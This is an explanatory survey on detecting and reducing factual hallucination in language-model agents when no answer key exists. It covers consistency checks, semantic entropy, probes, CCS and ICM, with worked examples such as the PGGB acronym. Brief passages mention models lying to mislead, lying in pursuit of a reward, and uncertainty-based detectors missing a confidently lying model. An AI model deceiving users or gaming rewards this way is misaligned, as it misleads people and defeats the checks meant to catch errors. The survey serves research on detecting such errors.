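# Measuring and reducing factual hallucination in language model agents without ground truth

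## What a factual hallucination is and what it means to lack ground truth

A factual hallucination is a plausible but false statement about the world that a language model presents as fact. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as web search, before it answers. Models and agents write false statements as fluently as true ones, so readers can learn little from the wording about which are false. Researchers usually count errors by comparing answers with ground truth, a trusted record of which answers are correct. No such record exists for much of the work that people give agents, and a body of research now studies how to measure and reduce errors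 without one.

The word "hallucination" is contested. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage. It also cites Hicks and colleagues, who object on philosophical grounds that a language model does not misperceive anything, because it is indifferent to truth. A definition based on whether a statement is true or false avoids that dispute, since it concerns only the statement and the world.

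Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Kalai and colleagues count all three answers as wrong, and attribute such guessing to the way developers train and score models.

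### Claims, abstention and calibration

A claim is one statement in a model's output that can be true or false by itself. Claude's reply about PGGB made several claims: that the letters stand for this fund, that the fund exists, that it trades in New York, and that this is the most common meaning. ChatGPT's reply began with a true claim, that PGGB can mean different things in different contexts, and then gave false information. A grader who marks whole replies would record one error for each chatbot, but not which claims were true and which were false.

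Abstention is a reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know". It is the only right reply to some questions, and testers can create such questions deliberately. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) invented names by shuffling words among the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then asked models to describe the nonexistent things. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, treated the nonexistent thing as real in 66% of cases, and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B did so in 11%.

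Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a model attaches 70% confidence to 200 answers, about 140 of them should be correct. If only 90 are, the model is overconfident. A forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell a rainy day from a dry one. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, a forecast of a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella. A calibrated model also still gets about 60 of the 200 answers wrong, and if it states them all as fact, without the confidence figure, its readers get about 60 hallucinations.

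### What hallucination is confused with

Factual hallucination is different from unfaithfulness to a supplied document. Suppose a press release says a factory opened in 2019, but it opened in 2017. An agent's summary that repeats 2019 is faithful to the press release but false, and correcting the date would make it unfaithful. Some tests measure only faithfulness. FaithEval, which Bang and colleagues include in their suite, contains passages that contradict common knowledge, and its graders count the answer in the passage as correct.

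Deception requires a speaker who has the true answer and states a different one in order to mislead. A lie and a hallucination can be the same sentence, but the distinction matters for detection because many of the available signals measure uncertainty, and a speaker who is lying may not be uncertain.

Errors that a model learns from its training data are harder to classify. If a model repeats a myth that it learned from thousands of web pages, Bang and colleagues do not count this as a hallucination. Their taxonomy has two kinds of hallucination. Intrinsic hallucinations are inconsistent with the user's input. Extrinsic hallucinations are inconsistent with the model's training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes them. They treat factuality, meaning correctness against established outside sources, as a separate matter, partly because the remedies differ. Abstaining when unsure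 reduces a model's hallucinations without adding to its knowledge, whereas a search tool can supply knowledge that the model lacks.

The distinction is a good one, but it has two weaknesses as a basis for counting. Outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, and Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in for it. Also, a person who acts on a false statement is no better off if the model copied it from its training data. A count of factual hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as fact, therefore includes copied errors. Their origin still matters, because a model is likely to repeat a copied error on every attempt, and a search may well turn up the page it came from.

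A model's "hallucination rate" also depends on how the rate is defined. On 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia, Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by answers attempted, which gives 27% for Llama-3.1-405B and 45% for GPT-4o. But the Llama model answered 43% of the questions and abstained on the rest, while GPT-4o answered 96%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers came to about 12% for Llama and 43% for GPT-4o, and correct answers to about 32% and 53%. GPT-4o's hallucination rate is therefore about 1.7 times Llama's when measured over attempted answers, and nearly four times Llama's when measured over all questions.

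### Three ways to lack ground truth

Ground truth is often missing only because nobody has time to check every claim. An agent might write 200 supplier profiles a day with 40 claims in each. At five minutes a claim, checking them all would take about 667 hours for each day's output. Any single claim may be easy to check. For example, the exchange's listings would show whether Claude's fund trades in New York. People can still get ground truth for some of the claims by checking a random sample.

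In other cases, a reference answer exists but is incomplete or wrong. Suppose an agent explains the abbreviations in a genomics paper and writes "PanGenome Graph Builder" for PGGB, while the grader's key contains only "Production Guild of Great Britain". The guild is a membership organization for people who work in film and television production, and it uses PGGB throughout its website. But the agent is also right, because *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024) uses PGGB as the name of software for comparing many genomes at once. An acronym can have several correct expansions, and a grader whose key lists only one will mark the others wrong. Adding the second expansion to the key does not fully fix this, because the grader would then accept the film guild's name in a genomics paper, where it is wrong. If the question comes without context, asking for more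 may be the best reply, and Kalai and colleagues mention this as something a reliable human assistant would do.

It is also harder than it looks to know that the chatbots' answers are false. Claude's is clearly wrong because none of its words begins with B. "Perfect Guard Group Buy" fits the letters, so showing that it is false would require showing that nobody uses it. A search that finds nothing is good evidence of that, but not proof.

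Some claims cannot be checked at present. An agent that investigates a server failure may blame a faulty disk after the operator has deleted the logs and scrapped the disk. An agent's forecast of next year's copper price becomes easy to check, but only after a year. Kalai and colleagues give the example of birthdays that no public source lists. A larger audit budget does not help with such claims. Evaluators can instead assess whether the agent's confidence suits its evidence, or estimate the error rate from similar claims that people can check, assuming the two groups really are similar.

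### Answer keys are disputed too

Benchmarks with answer keys, which researchers use to test every substitute for a key, have these problems too. TruthfulQA is a widely used set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Bang and colleagues reviewed the Llama-3.1-405B answers that the benchmark's multiple-choice scoring had marked wrong, and judged that more than 200 of them, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct. Some of these cases were due to the scoring method and some to the key. The key's answer to "What does 'WIKI' stand for?" is that it does not stand for anything, and Llama models were marked wrong for explaining that the word comes from the Hawaiian "wikiwiki". The key also lists recreational cannabis as illegal in every Asian country, which stopped being true for a time when Thailand decriminalized it after the benchmark's publication.

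In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of labeling method changes the result. They drew 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA. Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered each question, giving 900 question–answer pairs. One person labeled all 900 as hallucinated or not, using outside sources when the reference answer was not enough to decide. A second person independently labeled 300 of them, and the two agreed on 271.

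Raw agreement overstates how consistent labelers are, because two people who chose between two labels by tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p − e) / (1 − e), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Here p was 0.903 and e was close to 0.50, which gives a kappa of 0.81.

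The study relies on two rules for what counts as a hallucination. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference answer does not establish. Under the factual-correctness rule, which the human labelers followed, an answer is a hallucination only if it contains a claim that the reference contradicts or a specific detail that is false. If the reference is "Paris", the answers "Lyon" and "Paris, founded in 1887" are hallucinations under both rules. The rules differ when an answer adds something true that the reference does not establish. If the reference for the color of a clear sky is "Blue", the answer "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" is a hallucination under the faithfulness rule but acceptable under the factual-correctness rule.

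Valjakka and colleagues then applied automatic labelers to the same answers. The labelers included seven LLM judges (language models that grade another model's output), a program that tests whether the reference logically entails the answer, and ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. The figures below are for the 300 answers by Mistral-7B. The first column is derived from the study's error counts.

| Labeler | Share labeled as hallucinated | Kappa with the human labels |
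|---|---|---|
| Human | 51% | – |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 99% | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4, factual-correctness prompt | 59% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 54% | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual-correctness prompt | 52% | 0.71 |
| Strict entailment program | 96% | 0.05 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 28% | 0.39 |

The same 300 answers have a hallucination rate of 28% or 99%, depending on the labeler. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 answers that the human labeler had accepted. Claude Opus 4.7 came close to the human labels under either prompt, so a weak judge does not explain the disagreement. The amount of detail in the prompt does not explain it either. When Valjakka and colleagues used the smaller GPT-5-mini as judge and varied the prompt's rule and layout separately, the rule accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

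A better prompt does not fix the PGGB case, however. The factual-correctness prompt allows true additions to the reference answer, but it instructs the judge to label an answer as a hallucination if its core names a different entity from the reference. With the film guild as the reference, a judge that followed this instruction would label the genomics software answer a hallucination, even though that answer is also true.

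The judges disagreed with the human labeler more often on longer answers, which is the most worrying result for agents because their reports can run to thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Even with the factual-correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the labeler on 4 to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18 to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. The study used short English questions, small models and mostly one person's labels, so its percentages will differ in other settings. But the two human labelers disagreed with each other on nearly one answer in ten, and no automatic labeler can be shown to be more accurate than the labels used to test it.

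### The substitutes and their assumptions

A proxy is a measurable signal used in place of ground truth. Every proxy depends on an assumption about how errors behave, and fails when that assumption is false. For example, Müller and colleagues point out that methods which look for inconsistency cannot detect a model that is consistently wrong. The table lists the main proxies and one way each could fail on the PGGB question.

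| Proxy | Assumption | How PGGB could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A model's agreement with itself | Invented answers vary between attempts and known answers recur | The model gives "Perfect Guard Group Buy" every time |
| Signals inside the model | Probabilities or internal activity differ between true and false statements | The invented phrase is fluent and gets a high probability |
| Agreement between models | Different models make different mistakes | Several models learned from one mistaken glossary |
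| Peer prediction | An informed answer helps to predict other models' answers better than a bluff does | No other model has met the guild, so the true answer predicts nothing |
| Retrieved evidence | The sources are accurate and cover the question | The search finds only the film guild, and the genomics answer looks unsupported |
| A small human audit | The sample is random and the checkers are right | A checker from the film industry rejects the genomics answer |

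## Consistency: whether a model agrees with itself

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and higher settings make less likely tokens more common. Consistency methods use this randomness by asking a question several times and measuring how much the answers differ.

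The premise is that a model that has learned a fact puts nearly all its probability on one answer, while a model that is guessing spreads it over many plausible answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of both from Meta's 2023 open model LLaMA 2 Chat 70B. Asked which European country has fado as its national music, the model answered Portugal in every printed sample. Asked what the protein STARD10 does, it gave a different function each time: regulating a growth pathway, organizing the cell's skeleton, controlling meiosis, and regulating fat metabolism in the liver. According to the reference answer, the protein transfers lipids.

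SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) was an early detector built on this premise. It compares a model's response with further samples from the same prompt and treats inconsistency as a sign of error, so it needs neither an answer key nor access to the model's internals. One of its measures of consistency is the overlap of word sequences. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) points out that such measures often miss when differently worded texts mean the same thing. A model can then appear inconsistent when it gives the same answer in different words.

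### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this problem by counting meanings instead of wordings. Their method samples several answers to the same question, ten in their main experiments, and groups two answers together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A language model, or a smaller program trained to recognize entailment, judges whether they do. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" form one group. The entailment has to run both ways because "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but someone born in France may have been born in another town.

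The last step computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. If pᵢ is the share of the samples in group i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. This discrete version of the method needs only the model's text. Another version weights the answers by the probabilities the model gave them, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform similarly.

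One of their examples is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets a mutated protein called KRAS G12C. Models sometimes answer KRAS G12D, which has a different mutation. Suppose seven of ten sampled answers are G12C, two are G12D and one is EGFR, another protein. The three groups contribute 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, so the entropy is 0.80 nats. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or 2.30, if they all had different meanings. Bouchard and Chauhan turn the entropy into a confidence score by dividing it by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.65 here.

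The 0.65 depends only on the sizes of the groups, so it is not a 65% probability of being right. If seven samples had named the wrong mutation and two the right one, the entropy would still be 0.80. The score applies to the question rather than to any one answer, so a user who received "EGFR" would see the same score as one who received "G12C". Developers can use the score to rank questions by risk and have the system abstain, warn the user or run a search when the risk is above a cutoff. Choosing a good cutoff requires some answers that people have graded.

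### Results on older and newer models

The usual measure of such a ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and arithmetic word problems. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for both entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning and a classifier trained on the models' internal activity. This was a good result for a method that needs no labeled examples, but the models are now several generations old.

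The test was also harder than the task the method was designed for. Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. They did not aim to detect errors that a model repeats because its training data were wrong, lies told in pursuit of a reward, or systematic failures of reasoning. Because their test counted wrong answers of every kind, they regard 0.79 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. But a user who wants to know whether an answer is true has to worry about all wrong answers, so 0.79 is the relevant figure for them.

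On somewhat newer models, the results depend heavily on the type of error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared each model's answer at temperature zero with 15 more samples drawn at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples agreed with it in meaning. They ran semantic entropy on two test sets for each model, one where the wrong answers were all self-consistent errors and one where they all varied across samples. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, and the questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions.

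| Wrong answers in the test set | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Vary between samples | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Identical in meaning in all samples | 0.36 to 0.54 |

The second row follows almost from the definition. Self-consistent errors never vary, so their entropy is about zero. Correct answers vary at least occasionally, so they tend to look riskier. More worryingly, Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. They counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters.

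If that pattern holds, semantic entropy will detect a smaller share of errors as models improve. For example, a small model might get 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, giving the same wrong answer every time on 60 of them, while a larger model gets 120 wrong, also with 60 repeated. A detector that caught only the errors whose answers varied between samples, and caught all of them, would find 80% of the small model's errors but only half of the larger model's.

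Bouchard and Chauhan compared a wider range of detectors on several question-answering benchmarks. Methods that sample repeatedly or use token probabilities did consistently better than asking an LLM judge whether an answer was correct. The ranking of the methods changed considerably from one benchmark to the next, so a developer cannot assume that the detector that did best on someone else's questions will do best on their own.

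### Errors that repeat

A self-consistent error can be a misconception copied from the training data. Such a misconception has an entropy of 0 if the model repeats it in every sample. A self-consistent error can also be a stable false memory, a false association that one model happened to learn in training although hardly anyone has written it down. Tan and colleagues do not establish what causes these errors, but they found that a different model seldom repeats them, which suggests that many are not common myths.

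Drawing more samples helps detect a wrong answer only if the model sometimes gives a different one. If it gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, ten samples will all agree on it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With 30 samples that falls to 21%, but sampling takes three times as much compute. Raising the temperature makes the answers vary more, but it does so even when the model's usual answer is correct.

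This limits what a consistency check can do as a safeguard. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) calls semantic entropy "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows", alongside other layers of protection. Such a gate could stop a drug dose that changes from sample to sample, but it would let through a wrong dose that the model gives every time. A clinician told that the dose had passed the check might then examine it less carefully.

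Rewording a question is a stronger test than repeating it, because an error may depend on the phrasing. For example, a model might give the wrong author for a novel but omit the novel when asked to list that person's books. But a model is likely to repeat a widely copied myth however the question is worded.

### Being repeatable and being right

Two evaluations from 2026 measured consistency in current systems, and both had reference answers for comparison. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark, published in November, of 544 easy prompts in families of four close variants. In one prompt, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

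The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% on the families when one success within four tries was enough. They averaged 85.8% when a model had to get all four variants right on every try. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on that measure, at 92.4%, as Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

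These figures also imply that the errors were concentrated in a minority of families. Each family has four variants with four tries each, which makes 16 answers. If a model made errors at random on 3% of its tries, it would get all 16 right in only 61% of families (0.97¹⁶), and the actual average is much higher. The leading models could do the tasks but occasionally failed on some prompts. Repeated sampling is good at exposing such failures even without an answer key, because a model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong gives inconsistent answers.

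These results don't show that most errors of current models are of this kind. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, and only if people could solve it without special knowledge. The second rule excludes obscure facts, on which a model might consistently give the same false answer. Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting mugs, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and these are a different kind of failure from inventing a fund that trades in New York.

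To pass a family on this exam, a model must be consistently right, and a grader needs the answer key to check that. Semantic entropy measures only whether the answers are consistent with each other. A model that always counted five steamless mugs when there were four would have an entropy of 0 but would fail the family.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand on five criteria, with separate criteria for factuality and consistency. Consistency meant giving materially the same answer over time and when the question was asked in different ways. Many answers were accurate, and clear failures of consistency were limited to a handful of cases, including one in which a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

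Full Fact found several other weaknesses that a chatbot can repeat every day. Some chatbots presented rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Medical prescriptions, for example, are free in Scotland but not for most working-age adults in England, so a chatbot that always answered "Prescriptions are free" would be perfectly consistent and would mislead most of the country. Chatbots also gave outdated figures as current. When a benefit rate changes in April, an accurate chatbot has to give a different answer in May than it gave in March, so a chatbot that keeps giving the old rate scores better on consistency over time. Drawing samples within a few minutes avoids penalizing the accurate chatbot, because the facts rarely change in that time, but it cannot reveal that an answer is out of date.

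### True answers that vary

The opposite failure is a false alarm, in which correct answers vary. If a user asks for the name of a French river, ten samples might give the Seine four times, the Loire three times, the Rhône twice and the Garonne once. Every answer is correct, but the entropy is 1.28 nats, well above the 0.80 in the Sotorasib example. PGGB can cause a false alarm too. A model that has learned about both the film guild and the genomics software may alternate between them, and will then look less reliable than a model that repeats one invented answer.

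Answers that differ only in precision can also raise the entropy. Farquhar and colleagues report that the LLaMA model sometimes dated the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers into different groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. The difference matters only if the user needs the exact date, as a historian might.

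Bouchard and Chauhan describe a looser comparison that avoids some of these false alarms. Their score depends only on whether the samples contradict the original answer, so it stays high for "in 1998" and "on 1 October 1998". But invented claims can also be compatible. One sample might say that an obscure chemist studied in Leeds and another that she worked in York, and both could be false.

### Long answers and the cost of sampling

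An agent's report contains many claims, so two versions of the whole report will rarely entail each other. Regenerating it sentence by sentence does not help much, because the next sentence of a biography may be about the subject's family in one version and her career in another. Farquhar and colleagues therefore broke long answers into single claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim could answer. The original model then answered each question three times, and the method computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. A claim's score was its average entropy across the questions.

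They tested this on biographies that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. People labeled the 150 extracted claims as true or false. The method separated true claims from false ones better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. However, the rewritten questions can contain false premises. For example, "Which society gave her the 2009 medal?" assumes that she won a medal. If she did not, the model may still name the same society each time, and the method will miss the false premise unless another question tests it.

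The procedure also requires much more computation. For the agent that writes 200 supplier profiles a day with 40 claims in each, asking two questions per claim and generating three new answers per question adds 48,000 answers a day, not counting any entailment checks. This is still far faster than checking the claims by hand, but it may cost more than writing the profiles.

Checking an agent's consistency also requires choosing how much of the task to repeat. Repeating the whole task, including the searches, takes a lot of computation. Repeating only the final step takes much less, but every sample then draws on the same search results, so the samples may all repeat a mistake from one page. Token probabilities also require much less computation, since the model already calculates them while writing a single response. However, as Bouchard and Chauhan note, many commercial services do not give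 users access to them.

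## Signals inside the model: token probabilities, probes and coherent labels

To produce even a single answer, a language model computes numbers that the reader does not see. It passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which turns every token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations or a hidden state. The model then assigns a probability to each possible next token. Some commercial services give users the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, but only people who run the model themselves can read its activations.

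Token probabilities and the model's internal activations can both help predict which answers are wrong. Most methods learn to do this from answers that someone has already graded, so developers need ground truth to build the detector but not to use it. A few methods need no graded answers. With either kind of method, it is hard to tell whether the signal tracks what is true, what the model learned in training, or what people commonly say.

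### Token probabilities and P(True)

The simplest signal is the probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. Like word overlap, it is sensitive to wording, so a low probability may mean only that the model could have put the same fact in other words.

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) measured it by having a model propose an answer and then asking the same model whether that answer was true. Suppose a model answers that sotorasib targets KRAS G12D, then assigns a probability of 0.30 to "True" and 0.60 to "False" on the follow-up question. P(True) is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60), or about 0.33.

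Computing P(True) takes no labeled data, although a developer needs some graded answers to check its calibration, or to adjust it before using it to decide when to abstain. Kadavath and colleagues found that these self-evaluations improved when the model first saw many of its own samples. They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, before it proposes one. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task, but were less well calibrated there. A weakness of P(True) is that the same model proposes and judges the answer, so a mistake it learned in training is likely to affect both steps.

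Earlier detectors used the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens but ignored which tokens they belong to. Suppose a model gives "big" a probability of 0.6 and another word 0.3. A detector that reads only the probabilities cannot tell whether the other word is "huge", which would change only the wording, or "small", which would reverse the claim. In *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (October 2026) trained a small neural network on the ten most likely tokens at each step and their probabilities, using answers labeled as correct or not. Across three open models and three sets of questions, its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.72 for a similar network that received only probabilities. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose activations are not public, adding the tokens raised the average from 0.67 to 0.72, with no gain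 on the trivia questions.

The reason the token identities help is less clear. The detector represents each token by a fixed list of random numbers that contains nothing about the token's meaning, so it could learn that "huge" is close in meaning to "big" only from its labeled answers. It may instead have learned that certain words often appear as alternatives when an answer is wrong.

### Linear probes

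A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.3, the total would be 0.8 and the probability 0.69. Training chooses the weights so that the probabilities match the labels.

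Some probes need very few labels. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used fifty questions, each with one right answer and several wrong ones. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers, and scored new answers by how far their hidden states pointed in that direction. On models with up to 8 billion parameters, this score had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the answer's probability. However, the directions for factual reasoning, school biology and TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles in two of the three models compared. A direction from the factual questions did not work on TruthfulQA, so each new type of question may need its own fifty labeled questions. The paper also appears under a more skeptical title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which is a reason for caution about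 its claim that activations contain much more information than the output.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues built a stronger probe for long answers, using far more labels. They asked models for detailed answers on many topics, including biographies, citations and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then used web search to label each entity, such as a name, date or citation, as supported or not. If it found too little information to decide, the entity counted as hallucinated. The researchers trained the main probes on about 25,000 responses from five models. A probe gives every token a risk score while the model is still writing, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B. LoRA adapters are small sets of extra weights added to the model and trained together with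 the probe.

| Method | AUROC, long answers | Hallucinated entities caught when 10% of supported ones raise false alarms | AUROC, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

This is a large improvement, and the probe adds almost no computation to writing the answer. But suppose 10% of the 8,000 claims the agent writes each day in its supplier profiles are false. If the best probe performs as it did in this test, it catches 576 of the 800 false claims and also flags 720 true ones, so more than half of its warnings are false alarms. Obeso and colleagues also had the model stop and abstain whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way meant losing about half of the correct answers, and they consider the method not yet reliable enough for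 deployment.

Errors in the labels also limit what these scores mean. A person who checked 50 of the entities agreed with Claude's labels on 84%. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the labeling procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The probe therefore learns to predict imperfect labels made with a search engine, and most of the test uses the same kind of labels. The probe is also weaker on false relations between real things, such as a false claim that one real company bought another, where neither name is invented.

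### A signal for answering or abstaining

A model should abstain when it cannot answer a question. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to answer or abstain. Their September 2026 experiments used open questions with no definitive answer, reading passages that lack the needed fact, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. Just before the model wrote its first token, they took the score of the likeliest token that would begin an answer and subtracted the score of the likeliest token that would begin an abstention. A positive difference means the model is about to answer. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. The models still tried to answer more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

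Nguyen and colleagues then identified the parts of each network that affect this difference, typically about 5% of its components. The parts that favor answering are concentrated in earlier layers. The parts that favor abstaining act later, and often too weakly to reverse the result. When the researchers multiplied the output of the abstaining parts by up to three, false answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but abstentions on answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. These changes are nearly equal in size, so the intervention made the models abstain more often but hardly improved their ability to tell which questions they should answer.

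A small classifier trained on the activity of these parts, using 500 questions per benchmark labeled as answerable or not, did improve the decision. Needless abstentions fell to 12.7%, and the share of right decisions rose by 12 points to 81%. If the two kinds of question were equally common, this implies that false answers fell only to about 25% of unanswerable questions, so most of the benefit came from answering more of the answerable ones. The study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as naming the wrong target for Sotorasib.

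### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to train a probe for truth without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It turns each yes–no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word alone does not separate the two groups. Then it trains a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimizing the average over all questions of

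L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, it is 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs, adjusted for bias toward one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80% to 71%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. Activations can therefore contain a right answer when the output is wrong. CCS does not determine which of its two groups is the true one, so Burns and colleagues used labels in their tests to choose whichever assignment scored better, though they describe a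 way to do this without labels in principle.

The main objection is that other properties have the same structure as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes–no property of the questions fits the loss perfectly. Let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero, although h has nothing to do with the answer. The proof shows only that such solutions exist, so the researchers also tested which ones training finds. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes separated the two words perfectly. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice, the probes learned her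 opinion. CCS finds the most prominent property in the activations, which may not be truth.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) looks for a whole set of labels that fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a collection D of unlabeled claims and search for the true/false labels that maximize

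U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled claims) − I(D)

Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label. The sum, called mutual predictability, is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labeled true, and α sets the balance between the two parts. If the model gives three labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the sum is −0.43. For a less coherent set with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, it is −2.81.

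There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model finds likelier in view of the existing ones.
3. It repairs contradictions. If "5 + 5 = 8" already has the label "true" and "5 + 5 = 10" arrives, it compares the consistent combinations and takes the one with the highest U.
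4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, which helps the search to escape from a bad start. With the published settings, it keeps a change that lowers U by 2 about 82% of the time at the first step and 21% at the thousandth.

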